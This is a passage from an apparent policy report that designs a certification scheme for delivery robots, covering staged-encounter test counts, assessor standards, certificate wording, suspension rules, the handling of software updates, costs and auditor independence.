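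### From tolerable injuries to a number of tests

The most important figure is how often a robot may touch somebody who steps into its path. The scheme owner derives it in four steps:

1. The fleet covers 480,000 kilometres a year. In a preliminary trial, somebody steps into a robot's path about once every 10 kilometres, which makes 48,000 encounters a year.
2. The city council decides to tolerate at most one injury that needs medical treatment every two years, or 0.5 a year.
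3. An independent laboratory estimates that 1 contact in 20 causes such an injury. The fleet may therefore have 10 contacts a year.
4. Ten contacts in 48,000 encounters is 1 in 4,800.

By the rule of three, the robot must complete 3 × 4,800 = 14,400 staged encounters without a contact to show with 95% confidence that it makes contact in at most 1 in 4,800 encounters. At two minutes each, they take 480 hours, or 60 eight-hour working days on one test track. The tests use the whole robot, so nobody has to assume that its camera and scanner fail independently.

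Only the second step is a political decision, and elected councillors are better placed to make it than engineers or the company. The other figures are estimates that could be wrong. If 1 contact in 10 caused an injury, the limit would be 1 in 9,600 and the tests would take twice as long.

| Property | Requirement | Who sets the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No contact in 14,400 staged encounters | The council, through its injury limit |
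| Bias and fairness | 2,400 of these encounters for each of six groups, such as children and wheelchair users | The scheme's committee, with disability organisations |
| Robustness | At least a quarter of the encounters on wet paving and a quarter in low sun | The scheme's committee |
| Reliability | Less than one dangerous failure of the stopping system per million hours | Existing machinery standards |
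| Controllability | The robot stops within two seconds of a remote command or a lost connection in all of 1,000 trials | The scheme's committee |
| Security | Specialists fail to take control of the robot in 20 days of attempts | The scheme's committee |
| Traceability | An inspector can reconstruct 30 randomly chosen emergency stops from the logs | The scheme's committee |

The company's engineers advise the committee but have no vote.

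The results for each group are weaker evidence than the overall result. If the robot never touches a wheelchair user in 2,400 encounters, this shows only that the contact rate is below 1 in 800. Showing a rate below 1 in 4,800 for each of the six groups would take 86,400 encounters in total and 360 working days. The scheme accepts the weaker evidence, but the certificate has to include it.

The committee also needs a rule for failed tests. A robot that is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of getting through all 14,400 encounters by luck. If the company could run the series ten times without changing anything, the chance of passing at least once would be 40%. The company must therefore find and correct the cause of any contact before restarting the series, and the certificate lists every earlier attempt.

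### Who does the assessment

An annex to the 2024 draft matches each type of assessment with a standard for the people who carry it out. Applied to the robot, it gives this division of work:

| Activity | What the assessors do | Standard for the assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Check how the company controls software versions, staffs its supervision centre and investigates incidents | ISO 19011, or ISO/IEC 17021-1 if the audit leads to a management certificate |
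| Inspection | Examine the brakes, scanner and safety case, and check the software's hash | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Laboratory test | Run the staged encounters, cut the connection and try to take over the robot | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Witnessed street trial | Follow robots on ordinary deliveries for 2,000 kilometres | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Certification | Review all the evidence and decide | ISO/IEC 17065 |

CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) identifies the last of these standards as the preferred one for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems.

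Under the annex, a laboratory can demonstrate its competence through accreditation, peer assessment or self-declaration. For tests, inspections and certification, our scheme accepts only accreditation. Self-declaration would leave the city relying on a laboratory's own word about the most important evidence. The accreditation must also cover the kind of test being done, because a laboratory accredited to measure the strength of steel may know nothing about neural networks.

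The street trial cannot replace the track tests, because inspectors would see only about 200 encounters in 2,000 kilometres. Even if none led to a contact, the upper limit on the contact rate would still be 1 in 67 encounters. The inspectors look for situations that the track tests left out, such as a child hanging a school bag over the robot's camera, which the laboratory can then add to its tests. They also check the assumption that people step into the robot's path once every 10 kilometres.

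### What the certificate states

The 2024 draft suggests that a certificate should name the system, the requirements and their date, the intended uses, any excluded uses, the assessors and the expiry date. Our certificate has all of these and adds a summary that a councillor can understand:

> This robot, running software version 4.2, did not touch anyone in 14,400 staged encounters. The result supports a contact rate below 1 in 4,800 for encounters like those tested, and below 1 in 800 for each of six groups of people. The certificate does not cover darkness, frost, other districts, other software versions or privacy.

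The word "safe" doesn't appear, because readers would take it to cover situations nobody tested. The phrase "encounters like those in the test" is just as important, because staged encounters, however many, can't show what the robot will do when it meets something entirely new.

Each robot carries a number that anyone can look up in a public register to see the certificate's current status, since a printed certificate would still look valid after a suspension. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee, so a company should not rely on the certificate for legal protection.

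The certificate lasts for one year, so the robot passes through every season before the certifier decides on renewal.

### Surveillance and suspension

The draft distinguishes periodic from continuous surveillance without choosing between them. A fleet that sends data all day can have both. Every month, the company reports its kilometres, encounters, contacts and emergency stops. Four times a year, the certifier takes a robot off the street without notice and puts it through 300 staged encounters, including some that match the current season's clothing and light. Once a year, auditors visit the company.

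The limit of 10 contacts a year averages about 0.83 a month. The scheme requires an investigation after three or more contacts in one month. If the robots are exactly at the limit, this happens by chance in about 5% of months. If an update makes contacts four times as common, the probability of an investigation being triggered in the first month is about 65%. A threshold of two contacts would catch such a change sooner but would also raise many more false alarms.

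Contacts alone are not enough, as the closed freeway lanes in Waymo's case showed. The certifier therefore suspends the certificate, for the whole fleet or for the affected conditions, if:

- a robot contributes to a serious injury;
- the same dangerous behaviour happens again after a correction, even if it hurts nobody;
- a robot works outside its permitted conditions, for example in frost, and the company cannot show that it has stopped this;
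- the company uses uncertified software or hides an incident.

A suspension also needs instructions for what the robots should do. They finish their current delivery at half speed and return to the depot, because if 200 robots stopped where they were, some would block dropped kerbs. If the danger is too great for them to keep moving, staff collect them.

### When an update needs a new assessment

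The clause on updates in the 2024 draft contains only a note that begins, "Not sure how to tackle this." The drafters wondered how much a system can change and still be the one the certifier assessed. Without an answer, a certificate would soon be worthless to a company that updates its robots every month.

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, offer a precedent from security certification. They are international rules for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Each certificate covers one exact version. A developer that changes the product can send the certification body an impact analysis, which describes every change and its effect on the evidence behind the certificate. If the effects are minor, the certification body adds the new version to the certificate without another independent evaluation. After a major change, evaluators must examine the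 product again, though they can reuse results the change does not affect. Several minor changes can together count as a major one.

A version added in this way gets no new protection against attacks invented since the evaluation. Evaluators have to reassess the product for that, even if it hasn't changed. Streets also change, for instance when a city fills with rental scooters, so our scheme repeats some tests every year.

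The precedent's impact analysis does not carry over to neural networks. When engineers change one function in a firewall, they can often show which other functions the change affects. They cannot do this for a retrained detector, because every parameter may have changed. The scheme therefore treats every change to the detector as major, even if the company thinks it is small.

| Change | What must happen |
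|---|---|
| New colours in the customer app, which runs on a separate computer | The company records the change |
| A security patch that doesn't affect the path from the sensors to the brakes | The company tests and installs it at once, then sends an impact analysis within five working days |
| A new street in the same district | An inspector visits the street before the robots use it |
| Tyres or a camera from another supplier | The laboratory repeats the braking or detection tests |
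| A retrained detector | The laboratory compares it with the certified version and runs 3,000 staged encounters |
| Work at night or at a higher speed | The company applies for a new certificate |

The security patch is installed before the certifier reviews it because attackers could exploit the flaw during the review. Raising the robot's speed requires a new certificate because it greatly increases the braking distance.

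Repeating all 14,400 encounters for each new detector would take 60 working days, so the scheme uses recordings to reduce the work. The laboratory keeps 100,000 recorded encounters that the company has never seen, and runs both the certified detector and the new one on them. If the new detector finds everyone the certified one found, then by the rule of three it has fewer than 3 new misses per 100,000 encounters. The limit for the certified version was 1 contact in 4,800 encounters, or about 21 per 100,000. Even if every new miss led to a contact, the total would be at most about 24 per 100,000, or 1 in 4,200.

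That is slightly above the limit, so the company needs some margin from the start. If it runs about 2,400 more staged encounters in the first assessment, which takes another ten days, the total stays within the limit. (The two results hold together with at least 90% confidence, not 95%.)

The laboratory must always compare a new detector with the version that went through the full track tests. If it compared each version only with the previous one, every update could add as many as 3 misses per 100,000 and still pass. After ten updates, the total could reach 51 per 100,000, or about 1 in 2,000.

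Recordings have two weaknesses. The company will learn from any failures the laboratory reports, so the laboratory must replace those recordings. A recording also can't show what happens after the robot brakes differently than it did in the recording, so the new detector still needs 3,000 staged encounters, which take about twelve days. The company would probably release a new detector every three months instead of every month, which is a minor drawback.

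When an update corrects a known danger, twelve days is a long time to leave the old version on the street, so the company should lower the robots' speed or send someone to walk beside them until the new version has passed. Conventional software that caps the speed according to the scanner's readings would also make safety depend less on each new detector.

### Objections to the scheme

**Cost.** Suppose the scheme costs €600,000 over three years, including repeat tests. If each of 200 robots makes five deliveries a day, this comes to about 55 cents per delivery. For a start-up with ten robots, it would be about €11, which would probably end the business. ISO/IEC 42007 is also meant to limit costs by discouraging overlapping schemes that add expense but little value.

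Cities can reduce the cost if they share one scheme and accept earlier test results, which the draft allows. They could also give small fleets a limited permit. Ten robots have a twentieth as many encounters with pedestrians as 200 do, so at the same contact rate they injure a twentieth as many people. A city could let a small fleet start with fewer tests and a human attendant beside each robot, then require the full assessment before the fleet grows. It should keep the same contact limit for small companies, because a pedestrian's risk in each encounter doesn't depend on who owns the robot.

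Few organisations can assess delivery robots, because the work requires a test track, machine learning experts and experience with mobile robots. Dividing the work helps, because an auditor who checks version records doesn't need to understand neural networks. Several cities can also share a laboratory. There may still be a queue in the first years, and limiting the number of robots during that time would be better than accrediting laboratories that cannot do the work. Papakonstantinou and colleagues forecast that the capacity for independent audits will grow, and would raise the thresholds of their tiers as it does.

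If the robot company chooses and pays its certifier, a strict certifier risks losing the contract to a more lenient one. Accreditation provides some protection, but accreditation bodies review only a sample of a certifier's work.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, provides good evidence that a different payment system helps. Esther Duflo and colleagues let some factories go on choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For the other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

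Our scheme can copy this arrangement. The company pays a fixed fee to the association of cities, which picks an accredited certifier by lot and pays another laboratory to repeat a few hundred of the staged encounters. The association also needs oversight, since a mayor who has promised robot deliveries by a certain date may want a quick certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recommend that schemes publish their methods and conflicts of interest and regularly compare the decisions of different certifiers. Publishing the test results for every robot, including the failures, would let outsiders make that comparison too.
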